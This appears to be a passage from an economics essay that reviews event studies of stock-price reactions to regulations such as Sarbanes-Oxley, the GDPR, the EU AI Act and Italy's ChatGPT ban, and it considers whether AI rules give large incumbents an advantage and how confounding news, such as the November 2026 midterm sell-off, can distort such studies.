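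Two comparisons avoid most of this problem because only some companies were affected. The Act covered foreign companies that traded their shares in the United States in certain ways but not in others. Litvak's *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* describes an earlier study that compared both groups with similar companies in their home countries. During 2002 the covered companies lost value and the others did not, and the losses were concentrated among smaller, more profitable and better-governed companies. The other comparison uses the regulator's decision to extend the deadline for complying with the internal-control rules for companies worth less than $75 million. Coates and Srinivasan report that Peter Iliev found these companies' shares rose when the deadline moved. Investors evidently thought the controls cost very small companies more than they were worth.

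### Large and small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley

Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2007), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Value*, compared companies that would have to change a lot with similar companies that already did most of what the new rules demanded. This comparison answers a narrower question and doesn't require an estimate of the whole market's normal return. The rules included the Act and new stock-exchange requirements that most directors be independent of management. Of the 1,101 companies in this part of the study, 237 met at most one of four independence requirements and 610 met at least three.

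The study measured returns from November 2001 to October 2002 and matched companies by industry, size and the ratio of market value to book value. Among companies with the most to change, large ones outperformed their matches by 18.2 percentage points and medium-sized ones by 14.1 points, while small ones underperformed by 12.2 points.

This comparison is between large companies, so it doesn't show that the rules favored large firms over small ones. The large companies that gained were those with weak boards, and their shareholders seem to have expected the rules to restrain managers who had been serving themselves. This explanation resembles the customer-trust one, with investors in place of customers, and doesn't depend on rivals being harmed.

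The small-company result also changes with the benchmark. When Chhaochharia and Grinstein used a model based on the market's return and three other common patterns in share prices, small companies with weak boards had no significant abnormal return, while those with independent boards gained. So the 12-point gap may come mostly from the compliant companies' gains. Chhaochharia and Grinstein also doubted that the cost of finding independent directors could explain a 12% loss.

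A year is a long event window, but the gaps between the groups did not appear in the months before or after that year. Chhaochharia and Grinstein also found unusual returns on 24 July for companies of every size. They did not interpret the direction of that day's move because they could not tell what investors had already expected.

Other evidence also indicates that the Act was harder on small companies. Shakespeare describes a study by Engel, Hayes and Wang that found negative abnormal returns overall around the Act's passage, and worse ones for small and thinly traded companies. *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, by Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, compared American takeovers with foreign ones and found signs that the Act pushed small companies off the stock market in its first year. But a small company that goes private still competes for the same customers,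 so its large rivals gain no new sales when it leaves the stock market.

The Act did push firms out of one market, the auditing of public companies. Coates and Srinivasan report DeFond and Lennox's finding that 607 of 1,233 small audit firms left after the Act set up a new inspector for the profession. Their clients mostly went to other small auditors, whose average number of clients doubled. The firms that left had done worse audits than those that stayed. Another study found that audit fees rose by 74% to 86%. The remaining auditors may have been the law's clearest winners, but the big accounting firms are partnerships with no share price, so an event study can't measure any gain to them. A law requiring outside audits of AI developers could have the same effect.

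The Act also complicates the use of lobbying as evidence. Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jørgensen found that companies whose insiders lobbied against strict implementation returned about 7% more than similar companies in the months before the Act passed. Their shareholders apparently expected to benefit from a rule that their executives opposed. In studying the climate bill, Meng and Rode assumed that a company lobbies for its shareholders. That assumption is less safe when a rule restrains the executives who decide on the lobbying.

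### What investors expected from deregulation in 2016

If rules protect incumbents, news that the rules will be loosened should lower their stock prices, following the same logic as Eckbo's test of mergers. Donald Trump's unexpected victory in November 2016 was close to this kind of news for the whole economy, because he had promised to remove two federal regulations for every new one.

*Impact of Regulations on Firm Value*, by Santanu Kundu, ranks industries by the number of restrictions in the federal rules that apply to them. Over the ten trading days after the election, companies in the most regulated industries earned abnormal returns about 4 percentage points higher than companies in the least regulated ones. That was worth about $25 million to the average company and $27 billion in total. On average, investors thought regulation had been costing these companies money.

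The average combines two opposite effects. The gains were larger for companies with a high Tobin's Q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of its assets, which rises when investors expect growth. Among the most regulated companies, a Tobin's Q one standard deviation higher went with an extra gain of about 1.5%. But industry concentration one standard deviation higher, meaning that a few companies were more dominant, went with a loss of about 2.3%. Kundu concludes that regulation holds back companies with room to grow and lets sheltered incumbents earn more than competition would allow.

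Both can be true because a single company can bear the cost of a rule and enjoy its protection. A licensed hospital chain, for example, may find it slow and expensive to open a new site, and so may anyone who wants to compete with it. Deregulation removes the cost and the protection together, and the share price shows only the sum. Suppose the 4% gain applies to a company with average growth prospects in an industry of average concentration, and the effects simply add up:

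| Company in a heavily regulated industry | Gain from expected deregulation |
|---|---|
| Average growth prospects, average concentration | 4.0% |
| Growth prospects one standard deviation higher | 5.5% |
| Concentration one standard deviation higher | 1.7% |
| Concentration two standard deviations higher | −0.6% |

Only companies in the most concentrated industries would lose. This is the strongest sign in the cross-industry studies that investors saw some regulation as protection, and it suggests that such protection was unusual. It doesn't show that the largest companies in an industry lost more than the small ones, because Kundu's measure of concentration describes a company's market rather than its size.

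Trump had also promised lower taxes, new tariffs and more infrastructure spending, so Kundu controls for companies' expected tax rates, dependence on imports and exposure to government spending, and compares industries within the same broad sector. Such controls help most with alternative explanations that someone has thought of. In electricity generation, for instance, Trump's win was good news for coal and bad news for wind, so Kundu checked that pollution and environmental rules did not account for the findings. It is harder to rule out other reasons why concentrated industries in particular might have disliked his win, such as large exporters' fear of a trade war. Company accounts for 2017 to 2019 moved in the direction that the share prices implied, though the changes were not always statistically significant.

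Even with perfect controls, an election study would combine the effects of thousands of federal rules. Some of those rules probably protected incumbents while others only cost them money, and researchers can't tell which from stock reactions to an election. The same problem would limit what anyone could learn about a particular AI rule from the US midterm elections of November 2026.

### The GDPR and share prices

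The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the closest digital precedent for AI rules. It limits how organisations use personal data and, like the EU AI Act, applies to foreign companies that serve people in Europe. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher. The European Commission proposed it in 2012, the EU adopted it in 2016, and enforcement began on 25 May 2018.

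*Regulating data* (Motoki and Pinto, 2025) found that American companies exposed to the regulation lost between 0.7% and 1.1% of their value, relative to unexposed ones, in the week that enforcement began. Investors had known the date for two years, so prices should already have included most of the expected cost, and this loss probably understates the total effect. The fall may reflect new information about how strict regulators would be. Motoki and Pinto attribute part of the loss to slower sales growth. They also found that exposed companies became less likely to report a data breach, which saved them between $205 million and $561 million a year.

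In Europe the reaction seemed to go the other way. Arcuri (2020), in *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Implementation*, studied 357 listed financial companies in Germany, France, Italy and Spain and found significant gains over some event windows around the same date. But the study measured these gains against indexes of European banks, insurers, property companies and financial companies, all of which the regulation also covered. The result shows at most that the companies in the sample, many of them small, did better than the large ones that dominate such indexes. Italy was also in a political crisis that week, which hit bank shares hard, and a fall in the big banks could have made smaller financial companies seem to gain.

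### Market shares and funding after the GDPR

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites' use of outside services, such as advertising and visitor-tracking tools. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites cut their use of these vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so a standard index of market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained market share. By the end of 2018 the overall changes had faded, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators had watched most closely.

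A firm can gain market share and still lose business if the market shrinks. Suppose a vendor has 40 of the 100 contracts in a market, and the market shrinks to 85. If the vendor's share rises to 46%, it has only 39 contracts. It would need a share of just over 47% to keep all 40.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to European consumers. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cut exposed companies' profits by about 8% and their sales by about 2%. Large technology companies were relatively unaffected, while small technology companies' profits fell almost twice as much as the average.

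The share prices and the market shares are therefore consistent. Exposed companies lost money on average, and large technology companies lost less than small ones, as one would expect from a largely fixed cost. Motoki and Pinto's estimate is an average over many companies, so whether Google or Facebook gained in absolute terms remains open. A modest gain in Europe would also be hard to see in the share price of a company that earns most of its profit elsewhere, as with 3M and microfilm.

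Some large companies outside the technology industry seem to have benefited from the regulation. *Regulation as opportunity* (2026) found that among the lenders and payment networks in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, those with more business in Europe had larger increases in revenue and operating income after the regulation arrived. But size did not guarantee a gain. *Value of Data to U.S. Public Firms* (Liu, 2024) found that American companies with bigger legal departments cut their data processing by 11% relative to others, and that their sales fell by 1.2%. These companies may have obeyed the regulation more thoroughly, although a big legal team is usually considered an advantage under complex rules.

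Start-ups have no share price, so the closest substitute is venture capital investment. ITIF (2025), a technology-policy think tank, summarises a study by Jia and others of nearly 100,000 deals between 2014 and 2019. After the regulation took effect, the number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%, or about $1.6 billion a year. The comparison can't fully separate the regulation's effect from other factors that made American start-ups more attractive in those years. If the regulation did cause most of the fall, some of the companies it hurt never got started, so even a complete set of European share prices for May 2018 would have missed them.

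## What have studies of AI rules and share prices found?

The GDPR studies measured companies that use personal data. Similarly, the studies of AI rules measure far more companies that use AI than companies that build it. OpenAI and Anthropic were private on every date these studies cover, and the samples of hundreds of companies include only a handful of listed developers, such as Alphabet and Microsoft. Most of the rules concern privacy, hiring software or other particular uses of AI.

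### The AI Act and companies that already knew Europe

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal put its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who gets a loan. Negotiators later added the rules for general-purpose models, which apply to frontier developers. A share-price reaction in April 2021 therefore reflects product rules for businesses that sell or use AI in sensitive areas.

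Chen, Wang and Zhou (2026) measured that reaction in *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper. Companies that combined a deeper presence in the EU with faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns around the announcement. The paper describes these companies as having *jurisdictional capital*, meaning experience of the EU's regulatory environment that helps a company cope with new rules there. Company size, foreign business in general and lobbying did not explain the result. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI, for companies whose EU presence was stable and concentrated, and for companies with earlier compliance experience.

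Researchers usually test for a combination like this with a regression of the form

CAR<sub>i</sub> = *a* + *b* × EU<sub>i</sub> + *c* × AI<sub>i</sub> + *d* × (EU<sub>i</sub> × AI<sub>i</sub>) + *e*<sub>i</sub>

In the simplest version, EU is 1 for a company with a lot of business in the EU and 0 otherwise, and AI is 1 for a company that is hiring AI staff quickly and 0 otherwise. *d* measures how much more the returns of fast AI hirers exceed those of other companies when both have a lot of EU business than when neither does. The table uses invented returns, and *d* is 1.7 percentage points in both columns.

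| Company | If the rule hurts everyone | If the rule helps some |
|---|---|---|
| Little EU business, slow AI hiring | −0.5% | +1.0% |
| Little EU business, fast AI hiring | −2.0% | −0.5% |
| Much EU business, slow AI hiring | −1.0% | +0.5% |
| Much EU business, fast AI hiring | −0.8% | +0.7% |

A positive *d* therefore shows only a relative gain, which is possible even if every company in the sample lost value.

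### Incumbent advantage or regulatory skill?

The companies that did better were established in the EU but not necessarily large, so they fit only half the definition of an incumbent. The finding is still useful in the debate over AI rules because both sides usually assume any advantage goes to the biggest companies.

These companies may simply be better at complying. A company that already keeps the records the GDPR requires, and employs lawyers who deal with European regulators, can meet a new European rule more cheaply. If its competitors all stay in the market, its lower compliance costs limit its losses but don't produce a gain.

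If less experienced competitors leave the EU instead, the company may pick up their customers, and then skill becomes an incumbent advantage. Chen, Wang and Zhou have some evidence for this. Companies with a strong EU presence and growing AI staff increased the share of their revenue that came from the EU when their peers were less established there. The measure is imperfect, because a company's EU share also rises when it sells less elsewhere. A company with $100 million of EU sales out of $400 million gets 25% of its revenue from the EU. If its other sales drop by $50 million, the share rises to 29% even though its EU sales haven't changed.

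Scale in the EU could also produce the result without any special skill, because a fixed compliance cost is a smaller share of EU sales for a company that sells more there. Controlling for total company size doesn't remove this difference, since a huge American or Asian company may sell very little in Europe. But scale alone wouldn't explain why earlier compliance experience mattered, unless the companies with that experience also sold the most in Europe.

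Two other explanations do not involve rivals. On the day it proposed the Act, the Commission also published a plan to increase investment in AI across Europe. Companies with European operations and growing AI teams were the most likely to benefit. Investors may also have been relieved that the proposal was not harsher, and relief would be greatest for the companies with the most high-risk AI in Europe. Of the two, only relief accounts for the stronger effect in high-risk AI. The press had published a leaked draft a week earlier, so part of either reaction may have come before the official date.

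On balance, the evidence favours regulatory experience as the explanation for the returns, probably along with some gain at the expense of less experienced competitors. The evidence for capture is weaker, because lobbying did not explain the returns. Among frontier developers, the closest equivalent to an experienced firm would be one that already publishes a safety policy and tests its models as a new law requires. Such a company could do better than a larger rival that had not prepared.

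In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026) examined 526 AI-related announcements made between 2015 and 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600, an index of listed European companies. Most of the announcements described plans for AI. The average return over three days was −0.176%, a loss of about €35 million for a company worth €20 billion. Reactions were less negative when the company named a specific technology, worked with AI specialists or made its announcement after the release of ChatGPT. Mentioning EU rules such as the AI Act made no significant difference.

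That last result is weak evidence of what the Act is worth to anyone, because a company that mentions the Act in a press release tells investors nothing new about whether the Act will pass or what it will contain. The comparison may also have little statistical power. Suppose 50 of the 526 announcements mentioned EU rules and three-day returns had a standard deviation of 2%. The difference would then have to be at least about 0.6 percentage points, over three times the average reaction, to be statistically significant. The design does avoid event clustering, because the announcements fall on many different dates.

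### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's ban on ChatGPT was a much sharper event. On 31 March 2023, the country's data protection authority found that ChatGPT violated privacy law, and OpenAI cut off users in Italy. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check and letting people object to the use of their data in training. The authority had given no warning, so investors had little chance to anticipate the ban. The ban applied to a developer, but OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, and the companies studied were its actual or potential customers.

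Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, ranked industries by how far ChatGPT could do or speed up their workers' tasks. A portfolio that held the most exposed industries (information and professional services) and bet against the least exposed ones lost 1.5% in three days and 5.5% by the end of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Because AI-related shares might have been falling across Europe, they also matched Italian companies with companies elsewhere in Europe of similar size and profitability in the same industry. The more exposed Italian companies lost about 9% relative to their matches.

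Other measures of exposure gave similar results. Companies whose shareholders searched more for information about AI lost 6.8%, and companies that discussed AI more on their latest earnings call lost 8.7%. Bertomeu and colleagues also repeated the test for August 2022, when the rating agency Moody's lowered its outlook for Italian government debt. Exposed companies did not do worse then, so they don't seem to be unusually sensitive to bad news about Italy.

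The losses were larger for smaller and younger companies. This supports one explanation that Bertomeu and colleagues had considered, that small companies lose more because ChatGPT gives them cheaply some of the analysis that large competitors already do in-house. They had also considered that large companies might lose more, because they have the data and staff to get the most out of a new technology. A rule that removed an AI service therefore widened the gap between large and small customers of AI, although even the small companies were listed on a stock exchange. The median company in the sample was worth €315 million.

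It is unclear whether large companies gained in absolute terms. The total value of the Italian stock market did not change significantly during the ban, but an insignificant change in such a noisy total is not evidence of a gain. In a footnote, Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that large listed companies may have gained slightly because the ban protected them from smaller private competitors, and that this could have offset the losses. They also warn that nobody can reliably estimate what a whole country's market would have done otherwise, a problem Zhang also faced with Sarbanes-Oxley.

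The 9% fall is hard to explain by four weeks without a chatbot. A company worth 20 times its yearly profit would lose 1/240 of its value, or about 0.4%, if it earned nothing for a month. The fall must therefore reflect either fear of much longer restrictions or something unrelated to the ban. Within a week, however, people widely expected the service to return, though nobody had set a date.

The reopening also works as a reversal test of the kind Eckbo applied to mergers. The shares failed this test because they showed no notable recovery in the two months after the service returned. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the episode left lasting doubts about how European regulators would treat AI, which is possible because the authorities had just shown that they could switch off a tool overnight. But an unrelated cause would produce the same pattern, so the direction of the result is more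 reliable than its size.

The ban may also have lowered prices by making Italian shares harder to research and trade, since investors usually pay less for such shares. Analysts based in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies, and the gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares widened. Some of the fall may therefore have had little to do with productivity.

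Expert.AI, a Milan-listed company that sells data analysis, is the closest to an AI developer in the study. Six weeks before the ban, it had launched a platform that integrated GPT, the model behind ChatGPT. Its shares fell by about 8% on the day of the ban. One company's fall on one day proves little, but Expert.AI is the kind of small company that adapts someone else's model. A rule aimed at the large developer cut off its access to that model, so an exemption for small developers would not have helped it.

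### Biden's executive order

The rule closest to frontier safety is the executive order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Among many other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Kris Shen, 2025) studied how American share prices moved afterwards.

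Shen measured a company's exposure to AI by the share of AI-related words in its conference calls with analysts, using a vocabulary drawn from the titles of about 159,000 academic papers. Shen then sorted companies into five groups by exposure, giving each company equal weight. Over the ten trading days after the order, the most exposed group did worse than the least exposed by 1.84 percentage points (*t* = −2.49). The gap shrank when Shen left out large companies. After ChatGPT launched in November 2022, exposed companies instead did better by 1.49 points, and this gap shrank when Shen left out small companies. The presidential elections of 2016 and 2020, which changed expectations about regulation in general, produced no significant difference.

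Shen concludes that rules weigh mainly on large companies that already use or build AI, while new technology mainly helps small ones that are starting to adopt it. Large exposed companies seem to have done worse than the rest, which is evidence against an incumbent advantage, because they should have done better if investors had expected the order to shelter large AI companies from competition. This evidence covers the broad group of companies that talk a lot about AI. It may not hold for developers, since a bank that keeps mentioning chatbots to analysts can score higher on this measure than a company that trains models but says little about them.

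The timing weakens the result. The ten-day window starts on the day after the order, so it leaves out the immediate reaction. It also coincides with a rally in which the S&P 500 rose by about 6% as investors became more confident that interest rates had peaked. Shen adjusted for each company's beta, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu's point about errors in beta applies strongly when the market moves that much. If Shen's estimates overstated the difference in beta between the most and least exposed companies by 0.3, that error alone would produce a gap of 1.8 percentage points.

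OpenAI also presented a new version of GPT-4 on 6 November, within the same window. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that when one of five frontier developers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta or OpenAI) released a major model, the shares most sensitive to AI progress outperformed the least sensitive by 1.7% within about a week. After adjustment for other common patterns in returns, the gap was 0.9% and only marginally significant. Releases by other developers had a weaker effect. An ordinary model launch can therefore move AI-related shares by about as much as the executive order apparently did. OpenAI's launch probably raised the share prices of exposed companies, which would make the order's true effect more negative than the estimate.

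None of these studies measures the reaction to SB 1047, the Californian safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, or to SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Those bills target a few large developers, whereas the reporting duty in Biden's order applied to almost none of the companies in Shen's sample.

### Do AI rules make companies riskier to own?

A rule can change a share price without changing expected profits, by changing the return investors demand for risk. Suppose investors expect a company to earn $10 a share every year and want a 10% return. The share is worth $100. A law then ends uncertainty about how the government will treat the company's products. Compliance reduces earnings to $9.80 a share, but investors accept a 9.5% return because they no longer fear a surprise, so the share is worth about $103. The company has gained from the law, and its rivals need not have lost anything.

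Two of the three relevant studies are consistent with that story. William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan, accounting researchers at the University of Illinois, studied American states' and cities' AI laws, most of which restrict particular uses. According to Gies Business' *AI regulations and their mixed impact on business* (2025), they found that these laws reduce companies' risk and that shareholders view them favourably. They think this is because companies respond by hiring executives to watch for harm from AI and ensure compliance, which makes fines less likely. Most of the companies are businesses that use AI, and the finding does not separate large companies from small ones.

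In a companion paper, the same researchers found that the laws discourage innovation, because they differ from place to place and leave companies unsure what is allowed. They present the lower risk as a benefit and the reduced innovation as a drawback. But innovation often fails, as they point out, and a company that attempts less of it will usually have steadier profits. Some of the reduction in risk could therefore come from the reduction in innovation, in which case the lower risk would not clearly benefit shareholders.

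Kris Shen finds the reverse for large companies, where exposure to AI seems to make investors demand higher returns. Economists call a risk *priced* when shares exposed to it earn higher average returns as compensation. Shen compared returns from 2009 to 2024 for the tenth of companies with the most AI exposure and the tenth with the least. When larger companies were given more weight, the exposed group earned between 0.67 and 0.99 percentage points a month more than standard models predict. When all companies were weighted equally, the exposed group earned less than the other group. Shen interprets the first result as compensation for regulatory risk and the second as a sign that investors accept lower returns for a share in AI's opportunities.

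High past returns can also be luck. Large AI companies had a run of good news in those years that few investors had foreseen, and the gap grew in the most recent data. Shen addresses this with option prices, which reflect what investors expect rather than what happened. For companies in the S&P 500, they imply that investors expected the more exposed group to earn 0.45 to 0.73 percentage points more a month. This makes luck a less convincing explanation, but the extra return could still compensate for a risk other than regulation, such as the AI boom ending. Another method, designed to allow for risks that the standard models omit, gave mostly insignificant estimates. Shen thinks this may be because there were only 168 months of data.

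Yanhui (Patti) Shen's *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) uses news articles instead of company calls. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles on AI risks from 2016 to 2025, sorted them into topics by computer, and matched the topics to a published classification of AI risks. Four kinds of risk appeared often enough to track daily: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Shen then estimated how strongly each American share tended to move on days with unexpectedly heavy coverage of each risk.

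Only exposure to misinformation news was reliably linked to returns. Shares that rose most with this news earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that rose least, after the usual adjustments. The peaks in misinformation coverage consisted mostly of stories about AI policy, including the passage of the EU AI Act, American executive orders and state laws, and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore reads heavy coverage as a sign that policy is becoming clearer. On this reading, companies that invest a lot benefit when the rules become clear, and investors want extra return for holding shares that suffer when the rules stay unclear.

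This fits both the example of a company that gains from certainty and Ciconte and colleagues' result. But Shen interpreted the result this way only after seeing which risk was priced, and the pattern also holds in the years before ChatGPT, when governments had made few of these rules. The study doesn't measure the reaction to any single rule, and a clear law isn't necessarily a good one.

The classification also had a category for failures of AI systems themselves, the closest match to what frontier safety laws try to prevent. The *Journal*'s coverage did not provide a usable daily measure of this risk. Shen had expected that investors would not price it yet, reasoning that early failures mostly affect one system and its users.

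## What else could move AI share prices when a rule is announced?

Shen's event window for Biden's executive order also included a market rally and an OpenAI launch. AI share prices are rarely steady for two weeks, and the sell-off after the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 shows how many other events can be mistaken for the effect of a rule.

On 5 November the S&P 500 fell 4.4%. The chipmakers Nvidia and AMD fell 9.3% and 17.3%, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 9.8%. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost only 2% to 4%, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Nam (2026) blamed fear that a Democratic Congress and the states would crack down on AI and data centres, in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout*. These price falls don't by themselves show that investors expected tougher AI rules and thought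 the large model developers would be protected from them.

No government announced an AI safety rule that day, though, and the previous day's prices make the story harder to tell.

### Were the large developers protected?

The table combines the closing moves on both days after the vote. The figures for 4 November come from The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026) and Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*.

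| | 4 November | 5 November | Both days |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | +1.6% | −4.4% | −2.8% |
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −2% to −4% | +2% to +5% |
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2% to −4% | +2% to +4% |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | −2% to −4% | −1% to +1% |
| Meta | +1.4% | −2% to −4% | −3% to −1% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −9.3% | −12.2% |
| AMD | +1.0% | −17.3% | −16.5% |
| CoreWeave | −9.9% | −9.8% | −18.7% |

Microsoft's and Amazon's shares rose in absolute terms, while those of a smaller cloud company and the chip suppliers fell. At first sight this strengthens the case for an incumbent advantage, because it is the pattern expected when a rule raises rivals' costs. The Straits Times reported that some investors expected slower construction of AI infrastructure to give large technology companies a competitive advantage.

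Share price gains on 4 November didn't match which companies develop AI models. Alphabet trains its own frontier models but gained about half as much as Microsoft or Amazon, which have relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, fell 3.9%. Apple, which has spent far less than the others on AI data centres, rose 5.3%. Whatever raised Apple's share price probably raised Microsoft's too.

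When a company postpones a data centre, the chipmaker loses a sale, while the developer keeps its cash, at least for a while. Data centres brought in $8.5 billion of AMD's $13.4 billion revenue in its latest quarter, or about 63%, according to TechSpot's *AMD posts record $13.4 billion revenue as AI boom fuels explosive growth* (2026). Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses could threaten around 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States expects to add in 2028 (Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026)). If all of AMD's data-centre sales depended on American construction, losing 30% of them would cut its revenue by 19%, though the true figure would be lower because AMD also sells abroad. Still, exposure to construction can explain a large gap between AMD's and Microsoft's share-price moves, even if no rule sheltered Microsoft from competitors.

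Falling less than the index was also easy on 5 November, because Nvidia is so large that its own fall pulled the index down. If Nvidia made up 8% of the S&P 500, its fall alone took about 0.7 percentage points off the index. AP's *AI chip stocks drag Wall Street toward worst day* (2026) reported that roughly two in five companies in the index were up late that morning. Microsoft did better than Nvidia but worse than many companies that have nothing to do with AI.

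These prices may still reflect an incumbent advantage. A company that already owns data centres gains if others can't build them, much as the owners of existing copper smelters did. But CoreWeave owns working data centres and lost almost a fifth of its value. Its share price depended on rapid growth funded by debt, so a pause threatened the growth while the debt remained. If there was an advantage, it went to companies with plenty of cash and came from limits on construction.

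### Which day was the event?

Votes came in overnight, so investors knew most of the results before the American market opened on 4 November. That day's losses were mostly among companies close to construction. Vistra, a power company, fell 14%; Vertiv, which makes data-centre equipment, fell 13%; and the operator Hut 8 fell 23%. The large fall in chip shares "came a day late", as Gioino (2026) put it in *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*. Asian markets sold off overnight, with South Korea's main index down 5.3%, and the big American chipmakers followed.

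A researcher who chose 4 November as the event day would find that large technology companies gained a lot from the election, but choosing 5 November would show that they lost money. The election supposedly explained both a 3% rise in the Dow Jones index, its best day after a midterm since 1982, and a 3.4% fall the day after.

AP's *US stocks rally, and the Dow soars more than 1,000 points* (2026) was already reporting, fifteen minutes after the market opened on Wednesday 4 November, that Democratic victories in Texas might slow the building of data centres. AMD's shares were slightly up that morning. This makes it less likely that Thursday's fall came from investors needing a day to work out what the results meant.

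Researchers usually handle an uncertain date by using a longer event window, but here that would have let in unrelated news. Before trading began on 6 November, AMD was up 8% and Nvidia 5%, according to Moadel (2026), in *AMD Jumps 8%, Intel and NVIDIA Climb 5% as Chip Stocks Rebound*. That would have left AMD about 11% below its price of two days earlier. Over the weekend, news broke of a board investigation at Nvidia, and an index of chip shares rose 10.6% over the next four days, as MarketWatch's *AMD and other chip stocks slide* (2026) reported. On 19 November AMD fell almost 8% when a short seller's report coincided with a market reversal and investors selling to buy Anthropic, according to Phillips (2026), in *AMD Just Plunged Almost 8%, Lost $67 Billion and Kept Falling*. A study using a window of two and a half weeks would have attributed all these price moves to the election.

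### The other news that week

AMD published its results on the evening of election day and beat analysts' forecasts (Wheatley (2026), in *AMD beats expectations as agentic AI sparks its data center revenue growth*). Its data-centre sales were up 97%, and it forecast $17 billion in revenue for the next quarter (Dina (2026), in *AMD earnings*). These results can't explain the 17.3% fall in its shares two days later, but they probably lifted the shares on 4 November, when AMD rose 1.0% while the chip index fell 3.1%. Without that lift, AMD might have lost about 20% over the two days instead of 16.5%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that AMD would otherwise have moved exactly like other chip companies.

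Other companies' results moved share prices the opposite way. Qualcomm and Arm, which both design chips, fell about 11% on 5 November after weaker technology earnings, according to Gioino. So some of the fall in chip shares that looked like political fear was disappointment about sales. AppLovin, an advertising technology company, rose about 30% on strong results the same day, when investors were supposedly selling AI shares.

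There was also news about the whole economy. Oil fell more than 8% on 4 November because investors thought the election might hasten the end of the war with Iran, and recovered part of the loss the next day. The Bank of England raised its interest rate for the first time in three years. Altoona Mirror's *Brutal AI stock sell-off sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), an AP report, listed the cost of borrowing and fears of a bubble among the reasons AI shares had been swinging for months, and called the election an added challenge. Borrowing costs don't explain the day itself very well, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell from 4.90% to 4.84%. They explain CoreWeave better, since the price of insuring its debt against default reached a record.

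CoreWeave's shares were already falling sharply before the election. Reuters reported that they had at least halved since 6 October, and the fall was more than a third even without the losses of 4 and 5 November. An event study has to judge a day's return against how much the shares were already moving. If CoreWeave's daily returns had a standard deviation of 6% in the month before the election, its 9.8% fall on 5 November gives a *t* of 1.6 before any allowance for the market, which is too low to pass the usual significance test.

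### Limits on data centres are a different kind of rule

In November, voters passed most of the 41 ballot measures about slowing data-centre construction, and candidates for governor who favoured pauses won in several states. Supporters mainly objected to higher power bills and to having data centres nearby, but news reports call both these measures and safety laws "AI regulation". UBS expected state regulation of data centres to have the biggest near-term effect on shares, according to Kiplinger.

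The two kinds of rule affect different companies first. A law that makes developers publish safety policies and hire auditors barely changes how many chips they buy. A pause on construction affects chipmakers, power companies and builders immediately, and developers later, through a shortage of computing power. When chipmakers' shares fall much further than developers', as they did on 5 November, investors are probably reacting to the prospect of a construction pause.

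That inference can fail because some safety rules would also reduce demand for chips. A cap on the computing power used in training would do so, and a long wait for approval before each release might too. Export controls are also hard to interpret. A ban on selling advanced chips to China, which a government might justify on safety grounds, takes customers from Nvidia and AMD and makes it harder for Chinese developers to compete with American ones. If Alphabet's shares rose after such a ban was announced, investors might well be pricing in an incumbent advantage, but the rise would not show who gains from audits or safety tests. Researchers therefore have to classify each announcement by reading what the rule would require.

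### News about AI itself

News from one AI company can also move shares in other AI companies and in other industries. In early February 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool for legal work such as reviewing documents. Shares in Thomson Reuters, RELX and Wolters Kluwer, which sell legal information and software, fell afterwards. Johannesson, Wurgaft and Nguyen (2026) use this example in *How 'Spillover' Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* to warn that an event study's benchmark may already reflect the news whose effect is being measured.

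Measuring returns against an index that includes the affected companies understates their gains, and it can also exaggerate a company's loss if a rival in the index gains. In another of their examples, Intel announced delays to its next generation of chips in July 2020, and its shares fell while AMD's rose. If AMD made up 10% of the industry index and rose 15%, that alone would lift the index by 1.5%. If Intel normally moves one-for-one with the index, its abnormal return would look 1.5 percentage points worse than it was.

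For an AI rule, the error can be larger. If a safety law raises the value of every listed AI company by 2%, and the researcher measures each company against an index of AI shares, every abnormal return is zero. Johannesson and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with several benchmarks, such as the market alone or an industry index that excludes the affected companies, and checking prices within the day. If the results agree, the choice of benchmark probably doesn't matter much.

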